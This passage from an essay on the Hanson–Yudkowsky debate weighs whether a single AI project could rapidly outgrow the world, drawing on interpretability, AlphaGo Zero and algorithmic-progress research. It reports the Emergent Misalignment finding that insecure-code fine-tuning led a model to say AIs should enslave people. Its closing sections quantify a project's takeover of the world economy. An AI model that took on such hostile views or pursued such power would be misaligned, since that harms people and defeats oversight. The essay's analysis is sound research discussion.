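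Hanson answered with the economics of firms. A car company can make its own tyres or buy them from a tyre company. Economists who study this *make or buy* choice find that making something in-house tends to be better when it needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract that covers everything. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few gigantic firms, but Hanson notes that most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation. He thinks people who imagine one unified AI overestimate the advantages of size in the same way, and that beginner programmers often make a similar mistake about large systems with little structure.

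The comparison with firms is useful, but it doesn't clearly favour Hanson. The theory gives conditions under which a firm does better to make something than to buy it, and the critics believe that AI meets them. Two services that communicate through an interface can exchange only what its designers thought to include. Two parts of one network can exchange anything that proves useful in training, so they can coordinate far more closely than a car company and its supplier. Whether this closer coordination outweighs the benefits of specialisation depends on the task, and economists studying firms had no reason to measure it.

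Developments soon supported the critics on one point. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, and a month later OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model. Its successors each use a single network to translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He thought language models had significantly, but not decisively, weakened his argument that one system with such broad abilities would be too complex to build.

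Shah later made his claim more precise. For any task, he argued, a single network does better than an assembled system once it has enough data, computing power and size, and harder tasks need more of all three. As these resources grow, single networks take over tasks that used to need assembled systems, while people assemble new systems for still harder tasks. He expected assembled systems to keep handling the most complex tasks until AI is a little past human level, and did not claim to know what would happen after that.

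Hanson also thought the critics exaggerated how little structure the new systems had, and he expected systems with a wider scope to need much more. This was hard to check in 2019, because few tools existed for finding out what the parts of a large network did.

### Experts inside a network

A modern language model has little of the visible structure of a software library. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers with nearly the same design. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. Some parts of a layer move information between tokens, and others process it at each token. Engineers choose this general plan, and training determines what each part does.

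Many large models now use a design called *mixture of experts*, which sounds much more like Hanson's picture. Each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a *router* that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model store more without doing more calculation for each token.

The experts need not specialise in anything a person would recognise. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues described a model with eight experts in each layer, two of which process each token. They recorded which experts the router chose for different kinds of text. The router used the experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, and in only slightly different proportions for mathematics problems. The clearest patterns involved the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code.

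Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues found more specialisation by subject in *OLMoE* (2024). Their model had 64 smaller experts per layer and used eight for each token. Some experts handled far more scientific text or computer code than expected by chance. So the amount of specialisation depends on how developers design and train a model, and the name "expert" is a poor guide to it.

Developers can also build the separation in from the start. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert module on its own data, alongside a fixed copy of a public model. The developers then combine the experts into one model without training them together, and can remove any expert later if its owner withdraws permission. Across 31 tests, the combined model scored 41 per cent better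 on average than the public model alone.

This is the closest that recent research has come to a library of separately made parts. Independent groups improve different expert modules, and users can add or remove them. But every expert relies on the same public model, which supplies general knowledge of language and the common format that lets the experts work together. The largest version had 37 billion parameters, so it remains uncertain whether experts trained separately could match the strongest models, whose developers train all the parts together.

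### Removing and swapping parts

Specialised parts also appear in ordinary networks that nobody designed to have them. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for such parts in 18 language models with the method that Woolgar and colleagues used to find language regions in the brain. They picked out the small fraction of units in each model that responded much more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Switching off these units badly damaged performance on language tests, while switching off the same number of random units did not.

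Researchers have used tests from brain research to look for units in language models that specialise in reasoning or in understanding other people's thoughts. Some models had such units, but the results varied a lot between models. This makes language models look less modular than brains, in which the same specialised regions appear in roughly the same places in almost everyone. It also fits the idea that training can produce different internal arrangements that solve the same problem.

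Removing a part shows only that the model relies on it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), following single chains of reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Individual neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so they built a substitute model that imitates the original with 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others as the substitute answered a question, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original.

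Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The part of the process that finds a capital had accepted a different state, much as a library routine accepts a different input.

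Lindsey and colleagues also found parts that the model reuses in very different contexts. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with some specific to each. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted this overlap as a sign of how general the model's processing might be. Other features, which help add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, become active both in plain sums and when the model has to work out the year of a journal volume from the year the journal began.

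Programmers might call this good abstraction, which Hanson considers very hard to achieve. It developed during training without anyone specifying an interface. The larger model also shared a greater proportion of its features between languages than a smaller one did, which suggests that networks may get better at abstraction as they grow.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose to publish the successes. Their examples prove that reusable parts exist in a language model, but we can't infer from them how much of the model consists of such parts.

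### Improving one part alone

Hanson's modules must be parts that people can improve separately, which is a harder test than removal or replacement. Swapping a model's Texas features for California features changes which state the model represents, but doesn't make it better at geography. Nobody can yet improve a large language model's reasoning by finding and rewriting its reasoning features, as an engineer would rewrite a slow sorting routine.

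Developers usually improve a particular ability by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of one kind. They can leave the original network unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which they can later remove or replace. The adapter is stored separately, but it can still affect the model's behaviour beyond the ability it was trained to improve.

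Betley, Tan and colleagues showed how far the effects of fine-tuning can spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave people. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

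A change meant for one ability affected many others, so d in the model of linked parts was large. This gives both sides of the dispute an argument. Tangled systems are hard to improve by adjusting one part at a time, and developers have to retest everything after a change. But if narrow training can make a model worse at unrelated things, some kinds of training might make it better at many unrelated things.

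### The shared workspace

The most direct evidence for a general mechanism inside language models comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which takes its question from a theory of consciousness called *global workspace theory*. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work at the same time and mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. The workspace holds only a little at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of somebody reading a sentence. Circuits in the reader's brain control breathing and posture without the reader noticing, while the reader can describe and think about an image that comes to mind.

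Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it does. They measured how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer would affect the words it produces then and later. If h is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, the measurement is

J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ)

taken over many positions in a thousand pieces of text. The average is important. In one passage, a change might alter the output for reasons peculiar to that passage, whereas an effect that survives averaging reflects a general readiness to say a particular word. Applying J to the model's state at any moment gives a ranked list of such words.

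The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers asked a model to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lists contained "halfway" and "done" as it progressed, along with words about thoughts and consciousness. When the same model read code containing a bug, the lists showed that it had detected the bug.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed this part of the model's internal state, which they call the J-space. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do silently. The J-space works mainly in the middle layers and holds few concepts at a time. Its contents also connect to more of the parts of the network that write and read information than other internal states do.

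This resembles the brain's multiple-demand network, because damage to either shared system harms difficult reasoning more than routine language. It also poses the same problem for Hanson, because a small system shared by thousands of specialised parts could limit how well those parts work together.

The result doesn't show that language models are built like brains. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors for different kinds of input. During a single pass through the network, information moves through the workspace in one direction, whereas in the brain it loops back. Their method, which they describe as incomplete, detects only concepts that fit into a single token. Anthropic ran the study on its own models, but Stanislas Dehaene, whose reading experiments bear on the brain's modules, and his colleague Lionel Naccache have provided some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude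 possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which revised its report partly in response to their questions.

Nobody knows whether improving a model's workspace would raise its abilities, but one experiment in the paper shows that training can at least change what appears there. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its workspace. Removing those words from the workspace undid most of the improvement. The training changed the model's conduct rather than its intelligence, but it worked through a system that many tasks share, not through separate corrections for each task.

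Nobody designed the workspace either. It emerged from training on a huge variety of text, so the only direct way for a project to improve it might be to train a better model. That could still be a single change with wide effects, but it would look more like normal model development than a secret insight about intelligence.

### Tools and teams of agents

Meanwhile, modular design has returned outside the network, as developers give language models access to search engines, calculators, databases and programs that run code. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets any compatible model use any compatible tool. A model that multiplies badly doesn't need a better multiplication circuit if it can call a calculator, and developers can improve the calculator without changing the model.

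This also fills the gap in the library analogy, because the language model now does part of the programmer's job by choosing which routines to call and deciding what to do with the results. Improving either the model or the library can therefore make the combination more useful, even if the other stays the same.

Developers also divide work among several copies of a model. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent breaks a question into parts, sends other agents to research them, and combines what they find. With Anthropic's strongest model of the time as leader and a smaller model doing the searches, the system scored 90 per cent higher on the company's own test of research tasks than the stronger model did alone.

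Much of the gain has an explanation other than specialised services of the kind Drexler described. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate test of finding information online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Several agents can read more than one agent has room for, and that may help more than any specialisation. Anthropic also found that the approach suited most programming work less well, because fewer programming subtasks can run at the same time without constant coordination. Both the make-or-buy argument and the model of linked parts would predict this.

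The agents in such a team are modules in a different sense from the routines in a library, which have different authors and contain different knowledge. Anthropic's agents came from two closely related models and differed mainly in their instructions, so replacing those models with better ones could improve every role at once. The tools the agents use are closer to what Hanson had in mind, because thousands of organisations make and improve them, and competing projects can use the same search engines, databases and compilers.

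## Whether one discovery can improve most abilities at once

If a project had to improve thousands of modules one by one, most of Hanson's conclusion would follow, because no small team could do that much work. His argument therefore depends heavily on his third premise, that no new architecture or theory improves most modules at once.

People who defend this premise may mean that no general improvement exists, or at least none big enough to matter. Or they may mean that a single project could not find such an improvement and keep the benefits to itself. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since a general improvement might reach everyone's AI at about the same time.

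### Irreducible detail

In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson argued that although scientists keep finding better theories, the best existing theories in many fields imply that some things will remain unpredictable. Finance theory describes the overall distribution of investment returns, but it also implies that hardly anyone can predict the return on a particular share, because that ability would be worth a fortune. Codebreakers have no general way to break all codes, and must know many details about particular codes and their weaknesses. Ecologists can explain some broad patterns with natural selection, but to predict one detail of an ecosystem they must know many others, because the details have adapted to each other.

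Hanson then added intelligence to the list. He wrote that general theories explain what intelligence means, but that smart systems get most of their ability from many expensive parts. In a world of competing software firms, most ways of improving those parts would cost more than they earn. He concluded that there may be no undiscovered theory powerful enough to give the first project to find it an overwhelming advantage, and this was his main reason for doubting foom.

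Some of these comparisons are better than others. One reader objected that Hanson had grouped systems that have a fixed limit on predictability with systems that change in response to any new theory. Markets and codes are the second kind, because traders and codemakers work hard to defeat prediction. Most mental tasks, such as learning to read, have no such opponent.

Ecosystems are a closer match, but they also suggest a reply to Hanson. Nobody can derive the details of a rainforest from a short theory, yet the simple process of natural selection produced them. A simple learning method might likewise fill an AI system with details that no theory could supply. Those details would be as irreducible as Hanson says, but there would still be a single method to improve.

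Hanson also argued from his own years of AI research, in which the choice among reasonable architectures had made little difference. He thought other researchers had found the same. The blogger 1a3orn quotes him on this in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), which compares predictions from the 2008 and 2011 debates with later events. Hanson reported that older researchers usually found new architectures to be rearrangements of old ones. He thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that most of the big recent successes came from combining many small contributions.

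### A few deep insights

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and thought that only one or two of them might be really important. He considered hardware a minor obstacle, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson accepted that big insights exist, but he expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law, with a few that apply widely and many that apply narrowly.

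Yudkowsky's position is compatible with a mind made of modules, because the modules could all learn in the same way, as Cannell thinks the parts of the cortex do. A reader of Hanson's 2014 post added that the system would also need a general trick for applying this core method to different subjects, and that improving the trick would help every module too. The reader thought Hanson's view was basically correct if no such core method exists.

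Suppose a system has a thousand modules, each of which learns its job from examples, and someone discovers a way to learn just as much from half as many examples. The discovery would help each module as much as doubling its supply of examples, without anyone having to work on the modules individually. But a module with no examples would gain nothing.

### AlphaGo Zero

The first case both men discussed at length was a program that plays Go. In March 2016 a version of AlphaGo, made by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. That version had first learned from the games of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was trained without any human games.

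The developers also removed other parts of the earlier program. They gave AlphaGo Zero only the positions of the stones, without the board features that engineers had designed by hand for the earlier program. They used one network both to choose moves and to judge positions, instead of a separate network for each. And they stopped testing positions with rollouts, which are fast games played to the end to see who wins.

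AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random and improved by repeating a loop:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. It produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the winner, z.
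4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

For each position, the training step reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner, and the second measures how much the network's moves differ from the search's. The last term penalizes very large values of the network's parameters θ.

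DeepMind spent months training the program that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero was stronger after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also tested two of the architectural changes separately. Using a residual network, a design from image recognition that lets information skip over layers, raised the program's Elo rating by more than 600 points. Merging the two networks added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97 per cent of games. Both gains are very large, though Hanson had said he never saw choices between reasonable architectures make a very large difference.

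Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence for his side. Players had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and a program that ignored all of it played better. He understood Hanson to argue that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. He also emphasised that in two years, computer Go went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond human ability, without any AI redesigning itself.

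AlphaGo Zero's test results complicate Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge. AlphaGo Master used the new algorithm and architecture but kept the human games and hand-made features. It was rated 1,119 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. So most of the gain came with the new methods, and removing human knowledge added fairly little. These results still support Yudkowsky's view that architecture is important.

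The role of computing power is less clear than it looked at the time. Yudkowsky mentioned that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, but those were for playing matches, not for training. Training took 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken more than twelve years. DeepMind finished in three days, so it must have run about 1,500 games at once. David Silver, who led the work, told the news agency AFP that the result showed algorithms mattered much more than data or computation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. The better algorithm made the program stronger, but few people outside a company like Google could have run it on that scale.

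Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance. A sorting routine orders lists far better than any person, and linear regression predicts better than people do from the same numbers. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He argued that most real problems still need complicated combinations of tools, and that managing this complexity becomes the main difficulty. He compared the program to an unusually large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, and said that two big advances in a row would have impressed him more.

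DeepMind soon showed that the tool worked for more than one game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a generalised version called AlphaZero, given only the rules, reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours of starting from random play. The strongest chess programs before it had relied on decades of refinement by human experts, which is much closer to how Hanson describes software in general. But few jobs are like these games, which have exact rules, hide nothing from the players, and let a program easily practise millions of times.

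Yudkowsky complained in a podcast that Hanson's position seemed to allow no evidence against it until the world ended. But one reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would move towards Yudkowsky if scientists agreed that the brain is simple and uniform after all, or if AI systems became steadily more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

### Language models and human content

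Language models nearly pass the second of these tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat specialised programs using only a standard architecture and a lot of computing power.

In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had started to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import these statements, which now number about 25 million. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world, only English words in a tidy structure. Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011, and no leading language model needed Cyc.

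Hanson was also far too pessimistic about timing. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he repeated the estimate after AlphaGo Zero. In 2025, GPT-5 still had serious weaknesses, but it got full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of mathematics and of reading and writing. A single architecture and training method had improved performance in algebra, grammar and translation, without anyone writing a separate module for each.

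Hanson was closer to right about the importance of content. AlphaGo Zero could discard human knowledge because it could generate its own experience, whereas language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's lesson to be that people's accumulated skills are "crap", which doesn't fit language models well because they depend on those skills. 1a3orn notes that developers have to work out what proportion of the training text should be computer code. The technical report on Google's PaLM 2 model lists more people for work on the data than on the architecture. AlphaGo Zero was unusual even among game-playing programs. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, started by learning from human games.

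But Hanson thought teams would accumulate content piece by piece, as Lenat's did. A language model acquires it in bulk, using the same procedure for every subject. Established experts therefore now have less of an advantage from their knowledge than he expected, because a project with a good learning method and a copy of the internet can absorb most of what they have published, though it is harder to get what they never wrote down.

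### Training in one subject

Language models also allow a more direct experiment. If a model's abilities are separate, training it on mathematics should improve only its mathematics. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) describes the "math for AI" vision, the opposite hope that mathematical training will make a model reason better about everything.

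Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models trained to reason. They found that the gains of most models good at mathematics had not carried over to other subjects. The exceptions had learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The others had learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which here means imitating worked solutions.

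The public models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems by each method. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind. The researchers trained two copies by imitation, and the imitation column shows the one that did better at mathematics.

| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
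|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Other tasks (conversation, following instructions, common sense) | 46 | 21 | 53 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation more than halved its score on everyday tasks. On one test of following instructions, the model originally scored 69, compared with 42 after imitation and 70 after reinforcement learning.

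The transfer to other kinds of reasoning is smaller than it looks from the averages, because much of the average gain comes from one planning test. The original model scored only 11 per cent on that test, and both trained copies scored over 65. Without it, the average was 37 per cent before training, 38 after imitation and 46 after reinforcement learning. The original was also a raw model that had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected way, and it scored 10 per cent on one conversation test. Part of the improvement may therefore come only from learning to give answers properly.

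Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning most affected words that connect steps in an argument, such as "but" and "so". Imitation changed many words that had nothing to do with the problem. Perhaps reinforcement learning mostly strengthened habits that are useful in any argument, such as noticing a mistake and trying something else.

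Training a model on mathematics can also make it better at programming, which is a problem for the idea that abilities improve only one at a time. But the benefit was smaller outside mathematics, and the result depended heavily on a detail of the training method. The model had also already read a huge amount about the other subjects. The training may have taught it to use that knowledge better, and developers can't expect to keep gaining as much by repeating it.

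### Measuring lumpiness

Hanson has also tried to frame the disagreement statistically, in terms of *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. In 2018 he wrote that unusually lumpy progress in AI was the main reason he could see to expect one team to jump far ahead of the others. Research on innovation in general finds that most of its value comes from many small advances, and he thought the same was true of AI.

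Hanson proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. More important papers tend to get more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually uneven citations. In most fields, citation counts follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson predicted that machine learning would follow it too, but he didn't make the comparison, and nobody in the debate seems to have published one since.

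A match with other fields might not prove much. Hanson soon raised the possibility, which he thought unlikely, that citations depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of attention whether it was slightly or vastly better than the second best, and every field would have the same citation curve however lumpy its progress.

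The usual distribution of citations among papers is already quite uneven. It is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the citation counts follow a bell curve. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.1, the top tenth of papers receives about 43 per cent of all citations, and the top hundredth about 11 per cent. *Lumpiness*, a wiki entry on Hanson's use of the term, raises the question of why the argument for foom would need more than this ordinary amount of lumpiness.

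The same entry distinguishes lumpy ideas from sudden progress. Even if an AI needs many small insights, most of them might make little difference until the last one is found. The first atomic bomb required many separate inventions, none of which produced a nuclear explosion alone. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and by 2020 had found ten that each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the power of the first nuclear weapons and the size of the steamship Great Eastern. The list shows that large jumps happen, but it is a poor guide to how often, because the researchers looked for dramatic cases.

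*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much particular discoveries improved language models. It expressed each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of about 22,000 from all the improvements in methods between 2012 and 2023.

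Gundlach and colleagues first took small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the measured total was a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual gains, including the change of architecture. At this scale, progress looked like a modest accumulation of small improvements, much as Hanson would expect.

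The result changed with scale. The researchers compared the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's gain was a factor of about 8 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one that took more computing power. Extending the trend, they estimated a gain of about 77 at the scale of the largest projects of 2017 and 352 at the scale of the largest in 2023. A second change, which divided computing power better between larger models and more text, added a factor of 3.7.

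Together they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. If each tenfold gain counts equally, the two changes make up 88 per cent of it, and the switch to Transformers alone makes up 72 per cent. These gains are much lumpier than Hanson's account of software suggests, and the largest came from a general improvement, since Transformers became useful for images, speech and many other things besides text.

The figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the models of 2023. Their total is also less than a sixth of the earlier estimate. And the Transformer combined several existing ideas, including the residual connections that helped AlphaGo Zero, so one could reasonably count it as several smaller advances.

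Even if we accept the figures, the Transformer, the biggest discovery in the field, gained its advantage over years as projects spent more on computing, not in a sudden jump. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms can therefore look fast compared with an LSTM even when nobody invents anything, because the same Transformer gains more from each increase in scale. There would be no progress compared with another Transformer. This supports Hanson's belief that hardware sets the pace. It might also explain his experience as a researcher, because an architecture with this kind of advantage would have looked ordinary on the computers of the early 1990s.

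### Scoring the predictions

1a3orn judged each prediction in the debate by asking whether later events would have surprised a believer in Yudkowsky's view or a believer in Hanson's view more. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, less decisively, on whether ordinary AI would arrive before brain emulations. Hanson won on the importance of computing power and on two questions about sharing between AI systems. 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but the sample was small.

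1a3orn considered computing power the most important of these. People usually date the current era of AI from AlexNet, a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Its makers had not invented its main components. They wrote their program to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing more than 10,000-fold. One measure of better methods is the computing power needed to match AlexNet, which fell by a factor of only 44 over roughly the same period.

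Several commenters disputed this verdict. One thought that sending the paper describing the Transformer back to 2008 would have helped researchers much more than sending modern chips, and 1a3orn admitted that he would probably choose the paper too. But even a small AI company now needs machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputers in 2008, so Yudkowsky's guess that an old desktop would be enough is still a bad one for any AI that people can build. Yudkowsky could still reply, as he more or less has, that researchers use so much computing power only because they aren't clever enough to do without it.

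1a3orn left some questions open because neither man had been precise enough. One was whether progress needs a few insights or many. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which sounds like Hanson's view that progress needs many. A commenter replied that the first system to reach a new level usually has many unnecessary parts, and expected someone to match GPT-4 within a few years using simple code and no more than two new ideas.

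Another open question was whether simple architectures would apply to many fields. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued for this in the debate with his point about people designing cars. 1a3orn searched the text for this argument and could not find it. But other commenters thought 1a3orn was too kind to Hanson. They argued that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc implied that each new skill would take a lot of separate engineering.

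One commenter thought the success of very general architectures and the speed of progress towards advanced AI clearly favoured Yudkowsky. The commenter also thought the need for huge amounts of computing power and capital clearly favoured Hanson, as did the fact that large projects sell their results to the world. Dividing the credit this way is a better summary than the overall score, because Yudkowsky's successes concern whether general improvements exist, while Hanson's mostly concern whether one project could exploit them alone.

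### Finding a general improvement alone

Some groups soon built their own versions of AlphaGo Zero, although Yudkowsky had suggested after its release that others could not simply do so because they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open version of AlphaZero that won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Its makers published the program and the trained models. But they were following DeepMind's published method, so their success doesn't show how long others would have taken to discover it.

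Gundlach and colleagues' results make a secret discovery by a very small team in a basement look less likely. A team with a few ordinary computers might have invented the Transformer but measured less than a tenfold advantage from it. The team would have needed a budget like those of the largest projects to get most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has helped rich developers more than small ones. This only partly supports Hanson, because it favours the few companies that already have the most computing power.

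Hanson has accepted one way a general improvement could lead to foom. If a few simple tools were enough for almost every task in the economy, the team that found the last one might gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. He doubts that simple tools will ever be enough, though he agrees that nobody can easily prove it either way. Even if they were, the team's rivals would presumably lack only the last tool.

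A reader of his 2014 post offered the shipping container as an example of a single idea with enormous effects. Malcom McLean, an American haulier, treated the box, rather than the goods inside it, as the unit of transport, and world trade came to be organised around it. McLean could not have kept that gain for himself, because containers are of little use until ports, railways and lorries in many countries can handle them. A new learning method needs much less cooperation. A project with enough chips and data can try one on its own, and may see the benefit before its competitors know the method exists.

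## How much better than everyone else one project would have to be

A project that finds a general improvement first still has only a small share of the world's researchers, computers and money. To out-innovate everyone else, it must get far more innovation from each unit of these resources than they do. The *productivity multiple* is the project's innovation per unit of resources divided by everyone else's.

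Suppose the project holds a share s of the world's resources for innovation, and output is proportional to resources. Everyone else holds 1 − s, so the project matches their combined output when

productivity multiple = (1 − s) / s

We can also ask how fast a project must grow. If it starts with a share s of the world's capability, and the rest of the world's capability doubles every W years, then to draw level after t years it needs

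number of doublings = log₂((1 − s)/s) + t/W

The table takes W as 15 years, the doubling time of the world economy when Hanson wrote.

| Starting share | Productivity multiple | Doubling time to catch up in four weeks | Doubling time to catch up in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 2.8 days | 36 days |
| 1% | 99 | 4.2 days | 55 days |
| 10% | 9 | 8.8 days | 113 days |
| 30% | 2.3 | 23 days | 283 days |

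Hanson's scenario of a takeover within weeks is close to the top row. The project has to double about ten times in a month, while the rest of the world grows by about a third of one per cent.

A project that went from 0.1 per cent of the world's capability to half of it would increase its share 500-fold. By comparison, Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

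These figures depend on strong assumptions, including that output is proportional to resources. It may not be, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. If output grew only with the square root of resources, a project with 1 per cent of them would already produce about a tenth as much as everyone else, so it would need to become about ten times better, not 99 times. But the rest of the world works on millions of different problems, so it probably wastes less effort than the square root implies.

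A project that matched the rest of the world's output for a year could also still be far behind it in total capability. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7 per cent a year. If a project started with 0.1 per cent of the world's capability and added as much as everyone else, it would have less than 5 per cent of the total after a year. To catch up with everyone else within the year, it would have to average about 22 times their output, which is a productivity multiple of roughly 22,000.

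On the other hand, treating capability as a single quantity may overstate how much better one project would have to be. A project that was much better than everyone else at breaking into computers might not need to be better at farming.

### The world or the AI industry

A reader of Hanson's 2014 post pointed out that a project might only have to beat the rest of the AI industry, not the whole economy. A project with a fifth of the industry's resources would then need to be only four times as productive as its rivals, which means gaining two doublings on them instead of ten.

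But the AI industry moves much faster than the world economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, with substantial uncertainty. If we use that as the industry's growth rate, the project would have to double every three months to catch up within a year. To catch up in four weeks, it would have to double every 13 days, which is much easier than doubling every 2.8 days.

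The project would then have overtaken its competitors, but not the world. Forethought worked through what overtaking the world would require of a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital, and nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive capital. If the company's capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion after nine months.

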